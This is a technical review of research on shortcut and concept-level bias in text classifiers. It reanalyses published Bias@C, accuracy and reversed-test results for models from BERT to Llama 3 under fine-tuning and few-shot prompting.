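| BoolQ: history | yes | 5.21 | 50.63 | 0.82 | 2.73 |

For DistilBERT, Bias@C moved in the direction of the skew for 11 of the 12 review concepts, and its mean absolute value across all twelve rose from about 3.5 points to 8.6. Zhou and colleagues do not report these means or the other Bias@C averages below, which are calculated from their published values. The twelve-concept means also mix two scales, because a complete shortcut produces a smaller value with five labels than with two. The mean rose from 4.1 to 5.9 on the two-label datasets and from 2.8 to 11.3 on the five-label ones.

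Music on IMDB is the exception. Its Bias@C fell from 12.07 on the original data to 8.25 after filtering, although the filter removed every negative review that mentions music. One likely reason is that there were few such reviews to remove. Among the three concepts that Zhou and colleagues describe as highly skewed, Bias@C rose by only 2.2 points for style and 0.5 for food on Yelp, and fell by 3.8 for music. For the other nine, it moved towards the skew by 8.5 points on average. Where the filter adds little skew, chance differences between two training runs could easily outweigh its effect, and a single Bias@C value on a test set of this size already has a standard error of about 3 points.

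The same three concepts had a mean Bias@C of 9.0 on the original data, compared with a mean absolute value of 1.6 for the other nine. This fits the claim that skew produces bias even in ordinary datasets. It is weaker evidence than the filtering, though, because the concepts differ in other ways, such as how often they appear with words of praise like "stylish".

BoolQ "history" had by far the largest change, from 5.21 to 50.63. DistilBERT had barely learned the task even from the original data, with 57.85% accuracy on history questions, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that can rarely work out the answer from the passage has little else to use, and the filtered data contained a rule that always worked for history. Accuracy on those questions fell only to 55.22%, so the change would have been hard to detect from accuracy alone.

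### Accuracy with and without the concept

After filtering, DistilBERT's average accuracy across the twelve review concepts fell from 79.38% to 74.31% on texts with the concept (Acc@C) and from 78.08% to 76.56% on texts without it (Acc@NoC). Zhou and colleagues conclude that the bias affects texts without the concept less. The five-label datasets account for about nine tenths of the fall in Acc@C. Acc@C fell by about 13 points on average on CeBaB, but by less than one point on Yelp.

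The filter has a stronger effect on the five-label datasets. After it removes the negative food reviews from CeBaB, DistilBERT's fine-tuning data contains no food reviews with one, two or three stars. Acc@C gives every rating equal weight, so those ratings make up three fifths of the score. A classifier can lose many points on them even if it doesn't apply a general rule that food means a high rating.

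With two labels, the published figures also allow a closer look at what changed. Acc@C − Acc@NoC is the average of the two accuracy gaps and Bias@C is their difference, so the gaps on positive texts (Δ₁) and negative texts (Δ₀) are:

Δ₁ = (Acc@C − Acc@NoC) + Bias@C/2

Δ₀ = (Acc@C − Acc@NoC) − Bias@C/2

The results are approximate, because Acc@C and Acc@NoC come from label-balanced subsets of the test texts. For DistilBERT they come to:

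| Concept | Δ₁, original | Δ₀, original | Δ₁, biased | Δ₀, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: acting | +4.6 | +0.9 | +4.1 | −4.5 |
| Yelp: food | +4.9 | +1.5 | +5.6 | +1.6 |
| Yelp: price | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −4.8 |
| BoolQ: history | +0.5 | −4.7 | +23.2 | −27.5 |

The results for acting, price and history are consistent with DistilBERT using each concept as a shortcut to "positive" or "yes". After filtering, the model did worse on texts that contained the concept and had the true label that the filter had removed.

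Zhou and colleagues' opening illustration uses food as the concept in Yelp reviews. DistilBERT had seen no negative review that mentions food, yet it was more accurate on negative reviews with food than on those without it, so it clearly didn't label food reviews "positive" regardless of what they said. The Bias@C is 3.93 because the classifier was more accurate on both positive and negative reviews when they mentioned food, and the difference was larger for positive ones. That could reflect a mild lean towards "positive".

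### LLaMA 2 changed much less

Zhou and colleagues describe LLaMA 2's results as similar to DistilBERT's and take this as a sign that their findings hold for models of different sizes. The direction of the changes supports them, since Bias@C again moved towards the skew for 11 of the 12 review concepts, this time with comedy as the exception. If each direction were a coin toss, at least 11 of the 12 would move towards the skew about once in 315 tries. The concepts within a dataset share test texts, so they are not fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern.

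LLaMA 2's mean absolute Bias@C started at 3.6 points, about the same as DistilBERT's, but rose less, to 4.8. Absolute values slightly understate the effect because they ignore changes of sign. For service in CeBaB, Bias@C went from −3.44 to 3.12, a shift of 6.6 points that appears as a small decrease in absolute value. When direction is included, the average shift towards the skew was 1.8 points for LLaMA 2 and 6.3 for DistilBERT. Three concepts (size, color and CeBaB service) account for about three quarters of LLaMA 2's total shift, and the average for the other nine is 0.6 points.

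The contrast is even larger on BoolQ. LLaMA 2's Bias@C rose from 0.82 to 2.73 for history and hardly changed for country, while DistilBERT's rose by 45 points for history. LLaMA 2's accuracy on the original data was roughly 68% to 80%, so it could answer many more of the questions from the passages than DistilBERT.

LLaMA 2's two sets of results for BoolQ are also hard to reconcile. After training on the original data, its accuracy was 67.78% on questions without the concept "country" and 72.68% on questions with it, but 78.87% without "history" and 80.43% with it. If one model had been tested on one set of questions, its overall accuracy should fall inside both ranges, apart from small effects of balancing the labels. But the ranges are six points apart, so Zhou and colleagues either trained the model separately for each concept or used different test questions. Either way, a change of two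 points between the original and biased data means little on this dataset.

Unlike DistilBERT, LLaMA 2 lost almost as much accuracy on texts without the concept as on texts with it. Its average Acc@C fell from 82.4% to 80.2% and its Acc@NoC from 81.6% to 79.8%, again calculated from the published results. Nearly all of the loss came from CeBaB. Filtering on food there lowered LLaMA 2's accuracy by about 12 points on reviews that don't mention food and 10 points on reviews that do, while Bias@C rose by only 0.6. The filter made the model worse at rating restaurants in general but barely strengthened its association between food and good ratings.

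A classifier that makes few errors can't have a large Bias@C. LLaMA 2 was more than 97% accurate on Yelp, and given its accuracies on food reviews there, Bias@C could not exceed about 6 points. But this limit doesn't explain why the skew had so little effect. If the model had adopted the shortcut, it would have misclassified more food complaints, which would have lowered its accuracy and raised the limit. Instead, LLaMA 2 was still 98.8% accurate on Yelp's food reviews after training on data with no negative food reviews. The skew may have changed the model's confidence in its predictions, but Bias@C only changes when the predicted labels do.

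The comparison can't show that larger models resist concept shortcuts. LLaMA 2 is about a hundred times the size of DistilBERT, but it also learned from far more text before fine-tuning and was trained with LoRA. Zhou and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher for LLaMA 2 and batches twice as large, which halves the number of weight updates. Any of these differences could have reduced the effect of the skew. Fully fine-tuning a model of LLaMA 2's size, or training DistilBERT with LoRA, would help separate their effects.

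Results from Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that more thorough pre-training can either help or hurt a model's resistance to shortcuts. They fully fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, which are similar in size and design and differ mainly in their pre-training. RoBERTa, which was pre-trained more thoroughly, scored about 74% on the HANS test for reliance on word overlap, compared with BERT's 52%. On CivilComments, however, its lowest accuracy on any identity group was 55.7%, below BERT's 59.0%. The CivilComments shortcut is based on groups of people, which makes it more similar to a concept such as food than the wording-based shortcut in HANS.

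### What the filter changes besides the skew

Zhou and colleagues deleted texts from the training data themselves, so they can attribute the change in bias to the deletion, apart from chance variation between training runs. It is less clear which effect of the deletion was responsible, because the filter creates a skew but also shrinks the dataset, shifts the overall balance of labels and removes a particular kind of text.

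The overall balance should mostly affect accuracy. If a classifier leans towards "positive" for all reviews, its accuracy rises on positive reviews and falls on negative ones. These changes are about the same size whether or not the reviews mention food, so the subtraction in Bias@C cancels them. They don't fully cancel if negative food reviews mix praise and criticism more often than other negative reviews do, which makes them harder to classify. Even a slight lean towards "positive" would then cause the classifier to mislabel more of them, and Bias@C would rise even though the classifier doesn't treat mentions of food as evidence for either label.

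The loss of a particular kind of text is harder to deal with. A classifier trained without negative food reviews sees few examples of how people complain about food, so it may never learn from the training data that "bland", "soggy" or "undercooked" is negative. It will then misjudge some complaints. Accuracy on negative food reviews falls and Bias@C rises, just as they would if the classifier had learned that food means "positive". This gap would affect LLaMA 2 less than DistilBERT, because LLaMA 2 was pretrained on much more text and is more likely to have learned already that these words are negative.

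Two other training sets would help distinguish these explanations. The first, made by deleting the same number of negative reviews at random, would match the skewed set's size and label balance without linking food to "positive". The second would keep the food complaints but add enough positive food reviews to produce a strong skew. A classifier trained on the second set would have seen complaints about food, so any remaining bias towards "positive" would be better evidence of a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues report neither comparison.

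The study also tests only two levels of skew for each concept, the natural one and the most extreme one possible. It can't show how bias grows in between, for example when 80% or 95% of food reviews are positive, which is closer to what a practitioner would meet. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of other spurious correlations between 10% and 90% in tasks such as mathematical reasoning and answering questions about documents. Models often, but not always, did worse at the higher level. Those correlations did not involve concepts in reviews, so how bias grows with skew for food or service remains unmeasured.

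### Later work on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full comparison of original and biased data on a newer model, though several have used parts of it for other purposes.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used Zhou and colleagues' concept labels for Yelp, IMDB and the shoe reviews and reported Bias@C for Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned the model on skewed data, trained a second model (a reward model) to score answers, and then used reinforcement learning to push the classifier towards high-scoring answers. With an ordinary reward model, the mean absolute Bias@C over nine concepts was 14.0, compared with 5.5 for LLaMA 2 and 7.6 for DistilBERT in Zhou and colleagues' results for the same concepts on biased data.

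This doesn't show that the newer model is more prone to shortcuts. Its accuracy ranged from 38% to 79%, and on shoe reviews that don't mention style it was 38.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. LLaMA 2 reached 98% or more on most of the Yelp comparisons. Something in the longer training process evidently damaged the newer model's classifier, and a classifier that makes so many errors can have a large Bias@C for many reasons. Bias@C was negative for acting (−20.9) and style (−10.2), although the training data linked both concepts with positive reviews.

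Wang and colleagues also describe a different filter, in which every positive review mentions food, whereas Zhou and colleagues made every food review positive. If that description is exact, food reviews could still be negative, but reviews that didn't mention food were always negative. All the models they compared were trained on skewed data, so the results don't measure how much bias the skew itself added.

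In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on a stronger version of the skew in CeBaB. Every review that mentioned ambiance had four or five stars, and every other review had one, two or three. They tested the model on reviews with the opposite skew, where those that mentioned ambiance had the lower ratings. Averaged over at least ten runs, the model was less accurate on this test set than a model trained on data without the skew. But each prompt listed the concepts in the review by name, so the model could have relied on the word "ambiance" in that list without recognising the concept in the review.

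They also ran a version with food and no such list, which is closer to Zhou and colleagues' experiment. In that version, accuracy on the reversed test improved when the training prompts included an instruction describing the link between food and high ratings. This suggests that the model had relied on food when trained without the instruction. Together, these results make it unlikely that an 8-billion-parameter model is immune to a concept skew, at least when the skew covers the whole dataset.

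Fine-tuning with LoRA doesn't prevent shortcut learning either. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) used LoRA to train seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on several kinds of flawed data. One was CeBaB with a link between ambiance and high ratings, which they reversed for testing. They then tested whether further training on a model's own answers would strengthen or weaken the faults it had learned. This had no consistent effect on reliance on the ambiance link, which fell in about half of 173 runs. Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the first round of training didn't produce the intended fault, so their results show that models of this kind can learn the link but not how readily they do so.

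## Shortcuts inserted by design

Filtering real reviews changes more than the skew, and the links it strengthens may be partly genuine. Researchers can avoid both problems by inserting the shortcut themselves. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, added words, sentences or passages to ordinary texts, or rewrote their style, with a probability that depended on the label. They fine-tuned models on the altered texts, then tested them on texts with the same link and on texts with the link reversed. (Yuqing Zhou led this study. Yuhang Zhou led the one on skewed reviews.)

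### Seven shortcuts and a reversed test

The benchmark has seven shortcuts in three classes:

| Class | Shortcut | Goes with higher labels | Goes with lower labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | single term | the word "honestly" | no such word |
| Occurrence | synonym | one of 15 phrases, such as "frankly speaking" | no such phrase |
| Occurrence | category | the name of a country | the name of a city |
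| Style | register | formal language | casual language |
| Style | author | the style of Shakespeare | the style of Hemingway |
| Concept | presence | a passage on aroma | a passage on appearance |
| Concept | sentiment | praise for the aroma | criticism of the aroma |

The concept shortcuts use beer reviews. The other five shortcuts use Yelp reviews, rated from one to five stars, and Go Emotions, a set of short comments labelled here as neutral, amusement, joy or excitement. Zhou, Tang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B rewrite the texts for the style shortcuts.

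In the Yelp data, the base probability that a review receives the word "honestly" is 100% for five-star reviews, 75% for four-star, 50% for three-star, 25% for two-star and 0% for one-star. A strength setting, λ, multiplies these probabilities. The training sets use a λ of 1, 0.8 or 0.6, and the test sets always use 1. In the reversed test set, every one-star review contains "honestly" and no five-star review does.

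A classifier that ignores the word should be equally accurate on both test sets. One that used only the word would do best by predicting five stars when it is present and one star when it is absent, which would score 40% on the normal test and 0% on the reversed one. Unlike with Bias@C, a difference in difficulty between reviews on different subjects can't be mistaken for a shortcut.

### Two concept shortcuts in beer reviews

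The beer data contain separate passages and ratings for aroma, appearance and palate, which is how the beer feels in the mouth. The task is to predict the palate rating, which is 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. For the presence shortcut, Zhou, Tang and colleagues joined each palate passage to a passage on either aroma or appearance. When the shortcut is at full strength, the added passage is about aroma for every palate rating of 1.0, two thirds of the 0.8s, one third of the 0.6s and none of the 0.4s. Within each topic, they chose the passage at random, regardless of whether it praised or criticised the beer, so only its topic helps predict the palate rating.

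BERT's accuracy fell from 78.8% on the normal test to 66.4% on the reversed one. This is clear evidence of a shortcut, but it doesn't show that BERT used the concept of aroma. BERT might have relied on particular words, since passages on aroma share words such as "smell", passages on appearance often describe how a beer "pours", and the training and test sets use the same vocabulary. Every text also covers one subject or the other, so BERT might have learned only that appearance goes with low ratings.

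For the sentiment shortcut, every palate passage comes with an aroma passage of the same rating. In the reversed test, a palate rating of 0.4 comes with an aroma rating of 0.8, 0.6 with 1.0, and vice versa. BERT's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 69.5%. In this shortcut, the opinion about aroma predicts the palate rating. It isn't a concept-level shortcut in the usual sense, because every text mentions aroma and the mention alone doesn't predict the rating.

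At full strength, the label always matches both the aroma and palate passages. BERT receives only texts and labels, so its training data don't show which passage the label is meant to describe. Relying on aroma is a mistake only because the researchers intended the label to describe the palate. A classifier that used only aroma, and classified it perfectly, would fall from 100% to 0% on the reversed test, so BERT must have relied mostly on the palate passage even without information about which one was intended.

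### Why the drops don't rank the shortcuts

BERT lost accuracy on every shortcut at full strength. The table gives its percentage accuracy on the normal and reversed tests, averaged over five runs.

| Shortcut | Yelp | Go Emotions | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single term | 63.4 → 36.4 | 91.4 → 20.3 | |
| Synonym | 63.5 → 44.8 | 91.0 → 50.2 | |
| Category | 65.0 → 38.1 | 91.5 → 33.7 | |
| Register | 60.8 → 41.5 | 89.1 → 30.2 | |
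| Author | 60.4 → 33.3 | 73.7 → 18.7 | |
| Concept presence | | | 78.8 → 66.4 |
| Concept sentiment | | | 91.2 → 69.5 |

The drop is smallest for concept presence, but that doesn't show that concepts are the weakest kind of shortcut, because the two concept shortcuts appear only in the beer data and the other five only in other datasets. The dataset can matter more than the shortcut, since the word "honestly" lowered BERT's score by 27 points on Yelp and by 71 on Go Emotions.

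The datasets differ in several ways that affect the drop. For the occurrence shortcuts, BERT was trained on 9,500 Yelp reviews but only 1,619 Go Emotions comments. The beer training set has 2,000 texts. Yelp has five labels and the others have four. BERT's accuracy on the normal tests ranged from about 60% to over 90%, and a 71-point drop is impossible for a classifier that starts at 60%.

The mix of labels probably matters too. Zhou, Tang and colleagues also report macro F1, which gives every label equal weight. It scores each label by how many of its texts the classifier finds and how often its predictions of that label are right. The single-word drop on Go Emotions is 48 points in macro F1, compared with 71 in accuracy. The difference suggests that some labels have more texts than others and that much of the loss in accuracy comes from the most common ones.

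### Place names absent from training

The category shortcut belongs to the occurrence class, but it provides better evidence about concepts than the beer reviews do. Zhou, Tang and colleagues added a sentence such as "I wrote this review in Tokyo" to the start of each text. The training texts name 150 countries and 60 cities, and the test texts name 46 other countries and 40 other cities.

BERT's accuracy still fell from 65.0% to 38.1% on Yelp and from 91.5% to 33.7% on Go Emotions. If it had only memorised which names went with which labels, unfamiliar names would have given it no information about the label, and its accuracy would have been about the same on both tests. BERT also had little chance to learn individual names from the Go Emotions training set, where each appears fewer than eight times on average. It must have used something the new names share with the old ones, and its pre-training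 is the obvious source.

BERT may have used the difference between a country and a city, but other features could also separate the two lists. Many country names end in "-ia" or "-land". The countries come from a US government website and most of the cities from ChatGPT, which may have favoured famous ones, so BERT could have used how familiar a name is. Matching the two lists for length, spelling and frequency would help rule out these alternatives.

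The synonym shortcut has no such test. It uses the same 15 phrases in training and testing, so BERT could have learned them one by one.

The fixed sentence is a more serious limit. Every text opens with the same words, and only the name changes, so BERT only has to check one place and distinguish two kinds of name. An ordinary review can mention food anywhere and in many ways, or not at all. On Go Emotions, the added sentence even calls a comment a "review". The experiment shows that BERT can extend a shortcut to unseen members of a category when they appear in a fixed slot, but not that it would do the same for dishes mentioned throughout ordinary reviews.

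### The effect of shortcut strength

Unlike the study of skewed reviews, the benchmark includes shortcuts of intermediate strength, although even the weakest has a substantial link to the label. The table shows how many percentage points BERT's accuracy drops from the normal test to the reversed test.

| Shortcut | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category, Yelp | 26.9 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
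| Category, Go Emotions | 57.8 | 12.8 | 5.3 |
| Concept presence, beer | 12.4 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Concept sentiment, beer | 21.7 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

On Yelp, lowering λ from 1 to 0.8 replaced a country with a city in about 950 of the 9,500 training reviews, which reduced the drop by 70%.

A formula in Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, helps explain this result. They consider a classifier that has learned its training data perfectly, where the shortcut and the relevant content are independent once the label is known. For two labels and a shortcut value s, such as "city", the log-odds of its prediction are

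log-odds from the relevant content + log[P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)]

Take label 1 as five stars and label 0 as one star. At a λ of 0.8, 20% of five-star reviews name a city, as do all one-star reviews. Seeing a city therefore divides the odds of five stars by five, and strong praise can outweigh that. At a λ of 1, no five-star review names a city, so the name alone rules out five stars. (Matton and colleagues' formula assumes that every combination occurs, but the conclusion follows directly from the zero.)

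The country shortcut works differently because one-star reviews in the training data never mention a country, whatever the shortcut's strength. Even at a λ of 0.6, a perfect learner would therefore rule out one star whenever it saw a country, and would misclassify every one-star review in the reversed Yelp test. These reviews make up a fifth of the test set, yet BERT's accuracy fell by only 4.9 points overall. At lower strengths, BERT relied on the shortcut less than its training data justified.

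### Larger models

Zhou, Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, using a version of LoRA that compresses the original weights. They compared these with A2R, CR and AFR, three methods designed to make classifiers more robust. The table gives macro F1, in per cent, for the concept shortcuts at full strength.

| Model or method | Presence, normal | Presence, reversed | Sentiment, normal | Sentiment, reversed |
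|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.6 | 65.8 | 90.5 | 69.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 73.9 | 72.9 | 79.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.9 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 70.2 | 66.7 | 44.1 |
| A2R | 66.3 | 47.4 | 77.5 | 61.0 |
| CR | 68.0 | 62.0 | 78.1 | 57.0 |
| AFR | 76.5 | 61.2 | 88.9 | 66.7 |

All three Llama models lost at most two points on concept presence, while BERT lost 13. On concept sentiment, Llama 3 lost slightly more than BERT. Zhou, Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more robust, and suggest that better pre-training may even help a model pick up subtle shortcuts.

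The first claim is correct as worded, but it understates how much better the Llama models did than BERT. Across three Llama models and twelve combinations of shortcut and dataset, the Llama model had a smaller drop in macro F1 than BERT in 33 of 36 comparisons. One exception is Llama 2 13B with the "honestly" shortcut on Yelp. That result appears to come from a single run, because the published table shows a division error in place of the variance. The model also scored 17.6% on unmodified reviews, below the 20% expected from guessing.

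Another exception depends on the measure used. With formal language as the shortcut on Yelp, Llama 3's macro F1 fell by 25 points, more than BERT's, but its accuracy fell by only 8.6 points, compared with 19.3 for BERT. The macro F1 figures for the Llama models look unreliable. For example, Llama 2 13B has an accuracy of 72.6% and a macro F1 of 43.1% on the normal category test. With five equally common labels, that accuracy implies a macro F1 of at least about 60%. The likely cause is that the models write their ratings as text, and a number outside the valid range could count as an extra label with an F1 of zero.

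Llama 3's result on concept sentiment is harder to dismiss, because its accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1%. But the size of the drop varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 13 points, and at a λ of 0.8 the drop was only 0.1 points. Llama 3 relied on the aroma passage when the aroma and palate always agreed in the training data, but not when they disagreed in some examples. This is weak support for the idea that better pre-training makes models more prone to subtle shortcuts.

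The two Llama 2 models offer the cleanest comparison of size. The 13B model had the larger drop in macro F1 in nine of twelve cases, although several of the differences are small. With Shakespeare and Hemingway on Yelp, it lost 10.6 points of accuracy, while the 7B model lost 5.6. The larger model was therefore not more robust within this family, but the step from 7 to 13 billion parameters is small. The comparison with BERT covers a much wider range of sizes, but the models also differ in pre-training and fine-tuning, as they did in the earlier comparison of DistilBERT with LLaMA 2. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) also reports that larger models were more likely to use shortcuts when prompted, with or without examples.

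Unseen place names also lowered accuracy much less for the Llama models than for BERT. On Yelp, accuracy fell by 7.4 points for Llama 2 7B, 7.8 for Llama 2 13B and 2.1 for Llama 3. On Go Emotions, none of them lost more than 2 points. The models may have made little use of the added sentence, or they may have learned individual names that didn't appear in the test. A reversed test with the training names would show which explanation is right, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

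### Methods designed for robustness

A2R and CR are designed to select the part of a text that determines the label and base the prediction on it. AFR first fine-tunes BERT until it overfits, then retrains only the last layer, giving more weight to examples on which the first model did poorly. These are meant to be the examples where the shortcut misleads.

A2R's robustness depended on the type of shortcut. The category shortcut barely affected it, with accuracy on Yelp falling only from 50.5% to 50.1%. Zhou, Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because A2R selects whole sentences and can leave out the one that contains the place name. Leaving out a sentence cannot remove a shortcut that lies in the style of the whole text. When the shortcut was author style, A2R's accuracy on Yelp fell from 48.7% to 16.1%, a larger drop than BERT's.

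CR had a smaller drop in accuracy than BERT in all twelve cases, but a small drop can come from doing worse on the normal test. On concept presence, CR's accuracy fell from 68.6% on the normal test to 65.7% on the reversed test, while BERT's fell from 78.8% to 66.4%. CR was less sensitive to the reversal, but it was about 10 points less accurate than BERT on the normal test and no more accurate on the reversed one. On the reversed tests for both concept shortcuts, plain BERT was more accurate than all three robust methods.

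No model or method resists every type of shortcut. For the Llama models, the clearest evidence is that all three lost more than 30 points of macro F1 on both style shortcuts in Go Emotions.

### Later studies

There seem to be no published results for the full benchmark on models newer than Llama 3. In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024), two members of the original team, reused two of its datasets, again with BERT, to test a new training method. On their version of the concept-presence data, accuracy on the worst combination of label and concept was 90.0% with ordinary training, 92.0% with AFR and 93.0% with the new method. The high accuracy of ordinary training leaves little room to show an improvement, and each result comes from a single run.

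Other studies use similar designs with different data. The reversed test by Wichers and colleagues uses real restaurant reviews, so it covers a natural concept but lacks the control that random insertion provides. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite film reviews in the style of Shakespeare or of young people online. In their strongest setting, 90% of positive training reviews had the online style and 90% of negative ones had the Shakespearean style. In the test, they assigned the styles at random.

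Kasa and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy fell to about 27% on the worst combination of style and sentiment. GPT-2's fell almost to zero when it classified each review by choosing the label that made the text most probable. These results look worse than BERT's modest losses at a λ of 0.8, even though one training example in ten went against the link. But *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* reports only averages for its reversed tests, so the small drops at lower strengths could hide large losses on particular combinations, such as one-star reviews that name a country.

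## Skewed examples in the prompt

Fine-tuning shows a model thousands of examples that link a concept with a label, but a prompt usually contains only a handful. Zhou and colleagues tested whether eight examples in a prompt are enough to produce a concept-level shortcut. Their results are for GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

### Eight examples for GPT-3.5

In the skewed prompt for food, four example reviews mention food and are positive, and the other four don't mention food and are negative. In the balanced prompt, half of the examples mention food, but each half has as many positive reviews as negative ones. Zhou and colleagues measured Bias@C under both prompts with three different selections of examples and averaged the results.

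This design skews the labels of reviews both with and without the concept, whereas the fine-tuning filter skewed only those with it. In the prompt, every review that doesn't mention food is negative, so the absence of food predicts the label just as well as its presence does. A model could learn two shortcuts, from food to "positive" and from no food to "negative", and both would raise Bias@C. A classifier that always followed both would score 200 points, twice as much as one that used only the first and classified every review without food correctly.

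The measured changes were small, however. The table gives Bias@C, in percentage points, for eight of the twelve review concepts. The second column shows the label paired with each concept in the skewed prompt, according to the headings of the published results.

| Concept | Label | Balanced prompt | Skewed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size | negative | 0.95 | −2.64 |
| Shoes: color | positive | 9.46 | 10.99 |
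| Shoes: style | positive | 11.58 | 12.56 |
| IMDB: music | positive | 6.40 | 5.45 |
| Yelp: food | positive | 2.97 | 1.70 |
| Yelp: service | positive | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| CeBaB: food | positive | 0.66 | 3.24 |
| CeBaB: service | negative | 0.65 | −2.77 |

Across all twelve concepts, the mean absolute Bias@C, calculated from the published values, was about 3.6 points with balanced prompts and 4.4 with skewed ones. Counting shifts away from the skew as negative, the average shift towards it was 1.2 points, compared with 1.8 for LLaMA 2 and 6.3 for DistilBERT after fine-tuning. On BoolQ, Bias@C moved 1.1 points towards the skew for questions about countries and hardly at all for questions about history.

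Zhou and colleagues' text doesn't match the two rows for service in their results table. They write that they paired service with negative labels on Yelp, and that service's Bias@C on that dataset changed from positive to negative. In the table, the sign changes on CeBaB instead, and the headings pair service with negative labels on CeBaB and positive labels on Yelp. They can't have simply swapped the two columns, because the accuracies next to the Yelp values are about 98%, typical of Yelp and far above anything on CeBaB.

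If the headings are right, Bias@C moved towards the skew for nine of the twelve concepts, which would happen about once in 14 tries if both directions were equally likely. If the text is right about the prompts, Bias@C moved towards the skew for only seven, and the average shift was about half a point. Zhou and colleagues conclude that skewed prompts increase concept bias, but their evidence is weak on either reading.

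Average accuracy hardly changed either. It fell from 76.80% to 76.42% on reviews with the concept and from 76.37% to 75.58% on reviews without it. Accuracy changed more for some concepts. On CeBaB reviews that mention the concept, the skewed prompt lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for food and raised it by 3.5 for service. A skew has no obvious way of improving accuracy, so the choice of example reviews probably mattered at least as much as the skew. Three selections of examples are too few to average out that effect.

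### Are eight examples too few?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the effect is small because a few examples can't form a strong shortcut. They didn't vary the number of examples, but other researchers have.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, inserted an artificial cue, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut", at the end of every example with a particular label. They then added the cue to test texts with the other label. Their main experiments used only four examples per prompt. OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, normally classified 96.0% of short film reviews correctly, but its accuracy fell by 33.7 points when the sentence was in both the examples and the test texts. When the cue was only in the test texts, accuracy changed by less than 4 points, so the sentence alone did not cause the drop.

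More examples did not strengthen this shortcut. In tests with two to eight examples, three of the OPT models had their biggest drop with two examples, and the largest model had its biggest drop with four. Tang and colleagues also varied how many of eight examples contained the sentence, and including it in one example hurt performance more than including it in four. A few examples are therefore enough to create a strong shortcut, at least when the cue is a fixed sentence.

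The drop was largest when the sentence came at the end of the text and smallest when its position was random. Mentions of food in real reviews are closer to the random case and also vary in wording, which could make a concept harder to pick up from a few examples than a repeated sentence. But Tang and colleagues still found a noticeable drop when they used Shakespearean or biblical English as the cue, and text style has no fixed wording or position either.

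Tang and colleagues also report that larger models are "lazier", meaning that they rely more on such cues, but their results for the OPT models support this only for some cues and tasks. With a single inserted word, the average drop over four datasets grew from 8.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters to 18.9 at 13 billion. With the inserted sentence, it grew only from 29.6 to 32.9. They claim the same trend for information extraction, such as finding a director's name in a question about a film, but the 13-billion-parameter model had smaller drops on this task than the 1.3-billion one.

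Eight examples can also sway newer models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters to label short descriptions of animals "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples were labeled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were evenly split. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, still got 42% right when seven of the examples were labeled "cat", but 0% when all eight were.

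Liu argues that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of possible answers. That could not produce a concept shortcut in the GPT-3.5 experiment, because the prompts in that experiment contain both kinds of label equally often. Liu also repeats an earlier finding that randomly assigned labels do little harm. If a model uses the examples mainly to recognise a task it can already perform, it matters less which label each text has. This would explain the small effect of skewed prompts without reference to the number of examples.

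### Topic against sentiment

The skewed prompts leave the task ambiguous, because sentiment and the concept both correctly predict every example's label. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied this ambiguity in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one of their prompts, eight positive film reviews have the label 1 and eight negative Yelp reviews, mostly of restaurants and other services, have the label 0. The labels could stand for sentiment or for the source of the review. They tested the model on negative film reviews and positive Yelp reviews, where sentiment and source predict opposite labels.

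In January 2023, Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3: Davinci, a plain language model, and Text-Davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. The prompts contained no instruction, and the labels 0 and 1 gave no hint of the task. The researchers paired sentiment with several other features in the same way. In a second set of prompts, they changed half of the examples so that only the other feature still predicted every label. The table shows the percentage of test reviews that each model labelled by the other feature instead of by sentiment.

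| Feature competing with sentiment | Davinci, ambiguous | Davinci, changed | Text-Davinci-002, ambiguous | Text-Davinci-002, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or Yelp review | 43.9 | 99.7 | 7.6 | 99.3 |
| Contains "food" or "nice" | 4.5 | 36.8 | 2.2 | 34.3 |
| Short or long | 1.6 | 64.8 | 1.4 | 23.9 |
| Final punctuation | 1.7 | 26.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Word in capitals | 8.0 | 56.5 | 1.6 | 43.8 |

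Both models labelled reviews by sentiment more often than by any competing feature. But when sentiment conflicted with the source of the review, Davinci labelled 44% of the reviews by source, compared with 8% for Text-Davinci-002. Davinci could evidently detect sentiment, since it followed sentiment at least 92% of the time against each of the other four features.

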